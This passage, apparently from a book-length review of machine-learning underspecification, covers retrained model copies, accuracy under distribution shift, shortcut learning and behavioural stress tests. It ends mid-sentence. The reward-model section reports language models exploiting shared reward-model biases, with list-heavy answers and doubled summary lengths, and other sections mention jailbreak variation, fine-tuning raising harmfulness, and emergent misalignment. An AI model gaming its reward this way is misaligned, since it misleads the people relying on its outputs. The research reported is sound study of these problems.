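Another case study used a network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The records came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues wanted the predictions to depend on the patient's body, not on hospital routine. Staff usually measure creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, in the morning. They take extra samples at other times from patients who need closer monitoring, so the network could use the hour of a test as a shortcut.

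The researchers trained 15 copies, using five seeds for each of three network designs. For the stress test, they shifted the times of all of a patient's records by a fixed number of hours, then also removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The copies' scores fell and varied more. Some drop was to be expected, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carry some real information, so the differences between copies are better evidence than the drop itself. For two copies that differed only in their seed, the changes affected one's predictions far more than the other's, and the two copies' flipped decisions were mostly for different patients or times.

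A network trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test, so the engineers could have excluded that input without losing accuracy.

The genetic study varied a different small choice, which was the selection of variants used to represent the neighbouring variants inherited with them. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 risk scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection. The scores were about equally accurate for British people in the test data. Accuracy varied far more for people the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was 0.135. With 1,000 scores, this correlation is clearly above zero, but it is too weak to help much in choosing a score. A score built with the field's standard selection method was slightly more accurate than the others on the British data but no more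 accurate on the non-British data.

### The objection that the variation is noise

Retrained copies always differ a little, and most of this difference may mean nothing. The best evidence for this is Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023, first titled "Calibrated Chaos"). Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a network to sort small pictures into ten classes. Their accuracy averaged 94.4%, and the best copy scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

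To test whether the best copies were better at the task overall, Jordan split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other. Their seeds had happened to help with particular pictures but had not made them better at the task.

The explanation is that a copy's errors on different pictures are almost independent. About 36.2% of the copies classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 22.0% of the copies would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. This gives a way to subtract the luck. Let $p_i$ be the share of copies that are wrong on test case $i$, and $m$ the number of cases. The variance of the copies' true error rates is then approximately

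$$\frac{m}{m-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{error on the test set})-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(1-p_i)\right)$$

The sum is the variance that would arise if every error were independent. In Jordan's experiment, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149. Only about 0.033 points remain as a real difference between copies. (Variances subtract but standard deviations don't, which is why the remainder is larger than 0.004.)

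For predictors that give a yes-or-no answer, Jordan estimates how much the error rate varies between retrained copies by chance alone. If the copies have an average error rate of $e$ and are tested on $m$ cases, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{e/2m}$. For a hospital that retrains a program with a 5% error rate and tests it on 1,000 cases, this is about half a percentage point. The formula assumes that the share of copies answering "yes" matches the probability that a case is positive, so that a third of the cases for which a third of the copies answer "yes" really are positive.

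If the spread on stress tests were noise of this kind, the retraining protocol would be measuring luck. Jordan checked this with 1,000 copies of a network trained on ImageNet. The real differences between copies had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, 0.071 on newly collected photographs meant to match the originals, 0.18 on ObjectNet and 0.26 on sketches. Jordan concludes that noise does not explain the spread under distribution shift, and says the reason is unknown. The objection therefore holds for held-out scores but not for shifted data, and D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern with their permutation test.

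These real differences are small, however. On sketches, the best and worst of 50 copies would be a little over a point apart, which few users would notice. The gap is larger on the swapped sentences in HANS, probably because those sentences all depend on the same rule, while a large set of sketches mixes many kinds of difficulty, so copies with different strengths get similar overall scores.

Jordan's result also explains the near-zero correlations. If copies differ on the held-out test mainly by luck, their ranking on that test can't predict much. This applies to copies from one pipeline and leaves open whether accuracy is a useful guide when predictors come from different pipelines.

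Retrained copies of a fine-tuned language model sometimes differ in accuracy by more than test noise explains, even on familiar data. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation in true accuracy between copies was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between retrained copies of a language model was roughly twice the error from the test's limited size. If someone compares two training methods by running each once, the difference may therefore come from the random seeds rather than the methods.

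Predictors with the same average accuracy can also give different answers for the same individual. Two of Jordan's fully trained copies with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of pictures. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 produced almost as much disagreement, 5.14%, so fixing the seed would not make an individual decision much less arbitrary.

### Reward models

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the shifted data. But using some predictors, such as reward models, itself causes a shift. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer to a question. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to write answers that get high scores. As this training proceeds, the language model's answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and more like any that the reward model scores too highly.

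Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, applied the retraining protocol to reward models. D'Amour and Heller worked on both this study and the original, so the two aren't fully independent. For each combination of three tasks and three network sizes, the team pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each five times. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate. On the summary task, those with three billion parameters (adjustable weights), the largest size, predicted which of two summaries people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

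The reward models behaved differently in use. In one experiment, a language model wrote several answers and a reward model chose the best. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the chosen answers much lower than the reward model that chose them. Given 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining chose different ones more than half the time. That could be harmless if the top answers are almost equally good, so the lower scores are better evidence. As the researchers trained a language model against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of its answers became less and less similar.

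Combining several reward models helped. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used for selection, 87.3% when five with the same pretraining were combined, and 90% when the five had separate pretraining.

But all the copies shared some faults. In the data for one task, a helpful assistant, about 8% of the answers were lists. After training against the combined reward models, about half of the language model's answers were lists. On a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. The reward models all gave higher scores to answers with these changes, so comparing their scores did not reveal the faults.

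A reward model that ranks answers correctly can also be of little use in training if it gives them nearly the same score, because the language model then has little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the increase in reward during training correlated strongly with how much a reward model's scores varied between answers, whereas accuracy alone might not predict it. Reward models that were accurate on answers from a standard data set, but not on those of the language model being trained, also worked poorly for training.

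### Whether larger language models vary less

Scores vary less between training runs in larger models, but there is no good evidence that scale has removed the differences in behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained language models on programming problems, with three seeds at each of two sizes. Across seeds, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion. Small differences are to be expected here, however, because the test measured the skill the models were trained on. In one group of the larger models, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for the score but 1.3 for the rate of failures from exceeding resource limits.

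In the reward-model experiments, the gap between copies with different pretraining persisted from 220 million to three billion parameters. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found at three sizes up to one billion parameters that copies of a language model that differ only in their pretraining seed also refuse different harmful requests.

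Models with similar total scores can still differ in their individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar within each size, apart from two unstable runs, but agreement between runs on multiple-choice answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that results on gender-bias tests varied widely because the tests are unreliable. This calls for caution about the pronoun results from 2020, although chance alone would not make model copies cluster by pretraining run.

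When copies of a model differ only in their random seed, their average score can be unlike the score of any one copy. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), language models were trained to add numbers and then tested on longer numbers than those in their training. At many model sizes, some copies did well and the rest did badly, with few in between. A developer who trains one model at each size may therefore see a sudden improvement only because the larger model had a luckier seed.

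How much fine-tuning affects a model's safety can depend on the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every model tested more harmful. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion parameters ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

The largest models in this literature come from studies of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with between 8 and 671 billion parameters. Only two showed the effect consistently across seeds, and larger models were more susceptible.

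However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find fine-tuning runs that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better in general, and they found no strong examples. The bad behaviour seems to have come from the data and the model much more than from chance. They searched on only one narrow task, and they compared the runs by their fit to the training data, not by their score on held-out data.

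Few researchers can afford the experiments that would settle the question. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons of large models across several seeds are rare because even fine-tuning is expensive. Repeating the pretraining costs far more, and the largest such set that van der Wal and colleagues list has ten models with seven billion parameters each. Fine-tuning several copies of one large pretrained model is more affordable, but it probably understates the variation, since much of the difference between models in the BERT and reward-model experiments came from pretraining.

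## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

A model that is more accurate than another on familiar data, meaning held-out data from the training distribution, is often more accurate on unfamiliar data too. Most buyers can use this, because they know how well each model does on familiar data and are choosing between models that clearly differ in accuracy, such as an old program and its replacement. Held-out scores are little help in choosing between retrained copies of one pipeline, because the copies score almost the same.

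### A line through thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on unfamiliar data on the vertical axis. They scaled both axes with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Without the transform, any trend has to bend near the top, because no model can exceed 100%.

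On most of the data sets, the points lay close to a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ measures what share of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar data the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in ten classes | A new set, collected in much the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| The same small photographs | Photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
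| ImageNet photographs | A new set, collected in much the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-drawn household objects | The same objects in altered light and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

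The models included large neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training cases. Both kinds lay on the same line on the small photographs. Training a model for longer, changing its size or giving it more data moved it along the line but not off it. The models usually lost accuracy on the unfamiliar data, but an engineer who knew the line could predict how much. Earlier theory had only put an upper limit on the gap between the two accuracies, and almost any pattern could satisfy that limit.

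Miller and colleagues list the wildlife data among their precise trends, but this overstates the precision for models trained from scratch, where the linear fit leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained.

They also report clear exceptions. In one, models had to spot breast cancer in small images of tissue. The unfamiliar images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar images, accuracy on unfamiliar images ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The range stayed wide when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so differences in random seed were not the only cause. Making heavy random changes to the training images narrowed the range but did not remove it.

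Random noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues added the same amount of noise in every direction to the small photographs, the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data weakened to an $R^2$ of 0.44, although artificial fog had hardly weakened it.

### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified case. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The inputs for each label form a round cloud with spread $\sigma$, centred on $\mu$ for $+1$ and $-\mu$ for $-1$. A model multiplies each number by its weight in $\theta$, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy on familiar data is then $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma\|\theta\|)$.

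The shift moves the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1, and changes the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{unfamiliar accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The term with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ gives the line, which is the same for every model. The last term is a model's distance from that line and depends on the angle between the model's weights and the direction of the shift.

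If $\Delta$ is a random direction, that angle is almost certainly close to 90 degrees when $d$ is large, and the last term nearly vanishes. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its size is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Suppose $\beta=0.5$, the other constants are 1 and $\delta$ is 5%. The line then predicts no loss of accuracy. With 100 inputs, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data could still drop to about 93.4% on unfamiliar data, but with 100,000 inputs it would stay within about 0.05 percentage points of 95%.

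This holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. If $\Delta$ points exactly opposite to a model's weights, the last term is $-0.5$ however many inputs there are, and accuracy falls from 95% to 87%. Miller and colleagues mention an adversary who picks the shift after seeing the models. A shortcut that stops working can have a similar effect without an adversary. Many models learn the same shortcut, such as relying on ink around a lesion, so when a clinic changes how it marks lesions, the data shifts against all of those models at once.

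The simplified case also explains why noise weakens the linear relationship. Photographs vary a lot in some respects, such as overall brightness, and little in others. Adding equal noise in every direction therefore changes the shape of the cloud as well as its size, which lowers some models' accuracy more than others'. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise that varied in the same pattern as the photographs, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. However, the theory covers only models that add up weighted inputs, and it does not explain why fog preserves the line on real photographs.

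### How equally accurate models can still diverge

A tight line through models of very different quality is compatible with large differences between models of the same quality. Here are six invented models:

| Model | Familiar accuracy | Unfamiliar accuracy | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 60% | 0 |
| D | 80% | 70% | 0 |
| E | 90% | 85% | +5 points |
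| F | 90% | 75% | −5 points |

The best-fitting line puts unfamiliar accuracy ten points below familiar accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. You can safely use it to choose between B and E, but it doesn't help you choose between E and F, even though one of them makes 15 errors per 100 unfamiliar cases and the other makes 25.

How well a line fits therefore depends partly on which models the researchers include. If $b$ is the slope, $x$ the familiar accuracy and $r$ the distance from the line, then

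$$R^2=\frac{b^2\operatorname{Var}(x)}{b^2\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(r)}$$

Suppose a line with slope 1 relates accuracy on unfamiliar data to accuracy on familiar data, and models typically lie two points from it. For a collection of models whose accuracies on familiar data have a standard deviation of 15 points, $R^2$ is 0.98. For retrained copies of one model, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, $R^2$ is 0.0025, although the line and the typical distance from it are the same.

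The retraining experiments roughly met these conditions. The copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on pixelated ones, so a slope of 1 would give a correlation of only about 0.04 between the two scores. Fifty copies are far too few to distinguish that from zero. *Accuracy on the Line* and the underspecification study measured different things, so both results can be right.

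The distance from the line also varies with the kind of shift. It is small when the unfamiliar photographs come from an attempt to repeat the original collection, and Jordan's retrained copies also hardly differed on such photographs. The distance is so large for the tissue images that 95% accuracy on familiar images is nearly useless for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

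Some researchers took the line as a sign that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice. If models scored higher on familiar data by using shortcuts, they should do worse when the data change, yet they usually do better. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that shortcuts still work in most of the data sets behind this conclusion, so those data sets can't show what happens when a shortcut fails.

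Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a network trained to detect collapsed lungs. Many of its training images of the condition showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube would still pass a test at another hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment, but it would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

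Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut, and prove that the linear correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes the main condition, which is that the shortcut must reverse its correlation with the label, or become sufficiently less informative, outside the training distribution.

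If some skin programs rely on ink in the photograph more than others do, their ranking reverses once the ink becomes a less accurate guide than the lesion itself, even if the ink is still right more than half the time. Suppose the programs can all read lesions with 80% accuracy, and ink matches the diagnosis in 90% of familiar photographs. The programs differ only in how often they rely on the ink. On familiar data, a program that never relies on it scores 80%, one that always does scores 90%, and the rest fall in between. At a clinic where ink matches the diagnosis 85% of the time, the same two programs score 80% and 85%, so the ranking stays the same. At a clinic where ink matches only 70% of the time, they score 80% and 70%, and the ranking reverses.

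In practice, programs also differ in how well they read lesions, which tilts the line upwards again. A positive slope may only mean that these differences in skill outweigh differences in reliance on ink, so it doesn't prove that the shortcut is harmless.

Salaudeen and colleagues then audited data sets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections for testing models on unfamiliar data. In most of the data sets, accuracy on unfamiliar data still rose linearly with accuracy on familiar data. The paper calls these data sets misspecified and recommends looking for naturally occurring events that change the data, such as a pandemic.

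Calling these data sets "misspecified" is fair if the purpose is to test whether a training method removes shortcuts, but too strong for other purposes. The satellite data record a real change over several years, and the line is useful to someone who plans to use a model on next year's images. Choosing only data sets without a line would also not show how often the shifts that users encounter break a shortcut, and nobody has good figures on that.

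The lack of a linear correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data doesn't prove that models rely on a shortcut either, as the noisy photographs show. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data and irrelevant inputs together can be enough to make the correlation negative.

### Patients hidden in the average

Even when accuracy on familiar data correlates with accuracy on unfamiliar data across a whole data set, the correlation can fail for a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such parts. They trained between about 700 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which unfamiliar examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a subset of those examples, of a chosen size, on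 which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with familiar accuracy. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually.

A search like this could find a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers used one group of models to choose the examples and another to measure the correlation. For each data set, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

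| Unfamiliar data | All examples | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue images, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Everyday objects from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue images, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wildlife photographs from a new place | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
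| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The most striking case is the X-rays, where the correlation was 0.86 across all of them but −0.60 across the selected 77%. Both can be true because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises or falls, not by how much. For example, a better model might be one point less accurate on 77% of patients (down from 70% to 69%) and 20 points more accurate on the rest (up from 60% to 80%). Its overall accuracy would rise from 67.7% to 71.5%. The −0.60 correlation therefore doesn't show that better models put most patients at much greater risk.

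Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, which Salaudeen and colleagues take as evidence that OODSelect had not just collected hard or mislabelled examples. The result only partly rules this out. If nearly every model gets an example wrong, there is little variation to correlate with anything. A mislabelled image can also produce a negative trend, because better models disagree with the label more often.

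The result is more convincing where the subset corresponds to something a doctor would recognise. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and on patients with an enlarged central chest. But the selected images differed only modestly from the rest on the recorded attributes. For example, a label for miscellaneous pleural conditions applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all the images. A hospital could not easily use these attributes to tell which of its patients belong to the subset.

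Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models trained on images together with text, without further training on these data sets. On the selected subsets, the correlation for these models was positive and at least 0.62. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, since the public images may have been in the models' training data, or both kinds of data may be equally unfamiliar to them. The result is still consistent with the idea that the subsets reveal behavior shared by models with the same training data. Similarly, Miller and colleagues had earlier found that pretraining on ImageNet put models on a different line for the wildlife photographs, although not for the satellite images.

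### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital usually has plenty of its own scans before it has the diagnoses needed to check a model's predictions. There are several methods for estimating a model's accuracy from such unlabelled data. One sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar cases above it matches the model's known accuracy, then uses the share of new cases above the same threshold as the estimate. Another uses how often different models agree, because their agreement on new data is often linearly related to their agreement on familiar data.

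*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, using 29 unfamiliar data sets and 1,444 trained models. The methods ranked models fairly well on artificially corrupted images, where earlier researchers had mostly tested them, but generally failed on natural shifts in the data.

The comparison includes tests made up only of the subgroup on which models do worst. In one, the training photographs show mostly blond women and dark-haired men, and the test photographs show mostly blond men. A strong shortcut would mislead methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence or from agreement between models. A skin cancer program that relies on ink markings can give an inked, harmless mole the same high probability of cancer as an inked melanoma, so its confidence can't be used to detect the error. Other programs that rely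 on ink will make the same error, so they will agree with it.

### Pooled scores

Engineers who look only at the total score can miss a model's reliance on the shortcut, even when the test includes cases where the shortcut fails. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They inserted Morgan Freeman's name into some positive reviews and Adam Sandler's into some negative ones, then tested the classifier on reviews with no added name, the expected name or the misleading name.

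The experiment compared standard training with invariant risk minimisation, which trains on two or more sources of data and penalises reliance on cues whose relationship with the label differs between sources. The names matched the label every time in one source and 85% of the time in the other.

| Accuracy on | Standard training | Invariant training, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar reviews | 0.755 | 0.733 |
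| All test reviews pooled | 0.739 | 0.704 |
| Reviews with no added name | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Reviews where the name agrees | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Reviews where the name misleads | 0.574 | 0.671 |

With standard training, there is a gap of almost 30 points between reviews where the name agrees and reviews where it misleads. The pooled score doesn't show this gap because it combines both kinds of review, and it is less than two points below the familiar score. Someone who compared the two classifiers on the pooled score would pick the one that relies far more on the names. A weaker penalty reduced this reliance somewhat and gave a slightly higher pooled score, 0.745, so reducing reliance on the names doesn't always lower the pooled score.

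In another part of the study, Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the shortcut completely. They tried three ways of creating a shortcut on each of three text collections. Standard training had higher accuracy than invariant training on familiar data in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and lower accuracy after the reversal in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On book reviews with one kind of inserted word, for example, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 11.7% with standard training and from 75.8% to 67.2% with invariant training. The researchers built these shortcuts themselves and trained only the last layer of a small language model, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current systems. But the change in ranking, which occurred in all nine cases, matches the ink arithmetic for a shortcut that has become misleading.

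Gaps in accuracy between groups also occur when nobody has planted a shortcut in the data. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a standard model on intensive-care records. It was 80.0% accurate on average and 72.1% accurate for the race and gender group with the lowest accuracy. The gap was smaller for a registry of heart patients, with 95.1% accuracy on average and 93.3% for the worst group.

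Reporting a separate score for each group would reveal such gaps only for the groups someone thought to list. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that training a model to do well on its worst listed group does not in general protect an unlisted group, and can leave that group worse off than standard training would. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that when a group is small, engineers who try many settings may select a model that got two minority examples right by chance.

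### What decides the question for a particular use

How well accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data depends on whether the change between training and use breaks a shortcut that the competing models share. If two pneumonia programs both rely on metal tokens that appear in a hospital's X-rays, the more accurate program will probably still be the better one at a new hospital where the only change is slightly noisier scanners. Their order may reverse at a hospital that doesn't use the tokens.

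On film reviews with an added name, invariant training is more accurate than standard training only if the name misleads in more than about 60% of the reviews. Let $q$ be the share in which it misleads. Standard training has an accuracy of $0.870-0.296q$ on these reviews, and invariant training has $0.726-0.055q$. If names mislead in a third of them, standard training is right 77% of the time and invariant training 71%, so a user who cares only about total accuracy should prefer the classifier that relies on the names as a shortcut. If names mislead in 90% of them, standard training is right 60% of the time and invariant training 68%.

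For a hospital, the corresponding share is the proportion of its own patients whose token and diagnosis conflict. Held-out data from other hospitals give no information about this share. The hospital can estimate it to within about six percentage points from 300 randomly chosen local cases with confirmed diagnoses. It can also compare both programs directly on the same cases, which works even if nobody has identified the shortcut.

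## What tests of behaviour can establish

A hospital that suspects its pneumonia program of relying on metal tokens in X-rays can edit the images so that token and diagnosis conflict, instead of waiting for patients whose X-rays already show such a conflict. The program's outputs on the edited images then give evidence about what its predictions depend on, without anyone having to examine its internal workings.

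The hospital first writes down a contract, such as "Changing the token does not change the diagnosis." It also names a rival, a rule the program might have learned instead. It then chooses inputs on which the two rules give different answers. One such input is an X-ray of healthy lungs with a token from a hospital where pneumonia is common. The hospital also needs the reverse, diseased lungs with a token from a hospital where pneumonia is rare, because a program that always answers "healthy" would pass a test of only healthy lungs. Finally, someone runs the program and records which rule its answers follow. Pfungst's whispered sums worked the same way, because a horse could solve them by adding but not by watching faces.

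### Three kinds of stress test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes stress tests by subgroup, by shifted data and by matched inputs.

A subgroup test divides an ordinary test set by some feature, such as the patient's sex, and computes the accuracy of each part. If $D_a$ contains the test cases whose feature has the value $a$, the quantity is

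$$A_a=\frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_a}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The contract is that $A_a$ is about the same for every group. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, made this comparison for eight AI systems that answered questions about chest X-rays. The largest gap between women and men was 5.9 percentage points, and it occurred in a language model that received only the text of the question. The gap can't have come from how the model read X-rays, so it must reflect chance or a different mix of questions. A subgroup test shows that accuracy differs but not why.

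A shifted test compares a predictor's accuracy on a new distribution $P'$ with its accuracy on the original one. Engineers can create $P'$ by collecting new data or by changing every input in the same way, such as by blurring it. Lotfinia and colleagues asked another text-only model whether a condition was present in X-rays from two collections. Its accuracy was 57.5% on the first collection and 47.1% on the second. The model answered yes to nearly every question, and yes was correct for about 60% of the questions in the first collection but only 47% in the second.

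A matched test changes individual inputs and compares the outputs case by case. With one change $T$ and $m$ inputs, it computes the share of outputs that differ:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x_i))\neq f(x_i)]$$

The contract may require the share of answers that change to be near 0, as when someone draws ink next to a mole, or near 1, as when the edit removes what the answer should depend on. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part from each picture and asked models whether the part was visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reported the part as visible in 94.9% of the original pictures, but reported it missing in only 75.4% of the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it missing in 44.1% of the edited pictures.

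Matched tests are usually the best of the three for finding out what a predictor relies on. Each case serves as its own comparison, so a harder set of patients can't explain the result. Matched tests also reveal changes that cancel out in an average. If an edit turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same, although ten answers have changed.

### What a passed test is worth

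If the contract states that the token never affects the diagnosis, a single diagnosis that changes with the token shows that the predictor breaks the contract. It doesn't show which rule the predictor follows instead. The predictor may react to tokens or to any visible sign of editing, and the hospital can check by pasting a plain grey patch of the same size into the same place.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, summarises the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, in which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have detected a flaw if there had been one. Mayo applies this idea to methods for explaining AI models in *The AI/ML Wars*. If a method had no chance of finding a bias, the claim that there is no bias has not passed a severe test, even though the method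 found nothing.

Coston turns this principle into a statistical test for algorithms that may predict something other than what their makers intended. An admissions algorithm, for example, should predict grades better than it predicts an applicant's race or gender. It passes only if its error is reliably smaller for the permitted outcome than for the forbidden one, so an algorithm that predicts the wrong thing will probably fail. In Coston's example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. This doesn't prove that it was predicting race, because a sound algorithm can also fail the test.

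The Bayesian version of the argument quantifies severity. A held-out score of 950 out of 1,000 raised an engineer's confidence in the lesion reader only from 50% to 51%. A much smaller stress test can raise confidence far more, even when the alternative is a program that uses ink only some of the time. The 41 extra false alarms in the violet-pen experiment mean that ink changed the verdict for at least 38% of the harmless moles. Suppose a new program is equally likely to have this fault or to ignore ink, and that a program that ignores ink still changes its verdict for 2% of moles because no two photographs are identical. The engineer photographs ten harmless moles with and without ink, and no verdict changes. The probability of this result is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, if the program ignores ink, and $0.62^{10}$, or 0.8%, if it has the fault. The first probability is 97 times the second, so the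 engineer's confidence that the program ignores ink rises from 50% to 99%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the general formula for $n$ independent trials without a failure. If a trial exposes a failure with probability $q_1$ in a faulty model and $q_0$ in a sound one, the clean result multiplies the odds that the model is sound by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)^{n}$$

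Suppose a model that follows the intended rule passes a trial with probability $q_1$, and a model that follows a rival rule passes with probability $q_0$. If trials are independent given the rule, each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by $q_1/q_0$. With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, a single pass multiplies the odds by 9. With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.85$, five passes multiply them by only about 1.3. If the two probabilities are equal, a pass leaves the odds unchanged however often the test catches faulty models, because it fails sound ones just as often. A good test is therefore one that a model following the intended rule will probably pass and a model following the rival will probably fail.

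The formula also shows why tests provide little evidence about rare faults. Kaur considers using 520 harmful requests to test whether a model gives harmful answers at some rate or at half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no harmful answers raises confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 93%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises it only to 56%.

### The cheapest test that separates two models

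In the examples above, someone had to think of the edit. Khanzadeh and colleagues, whose coloured-digit networks made no held-out errors but failed on a quarter of edits, published a way to compute it in September 2026. Each edit has a cost, such as the size of a colour change. The separation cost of two causal models, $P$ and $P'$, that fit the same data is the cost of the cheapest edit to which they respond differently:

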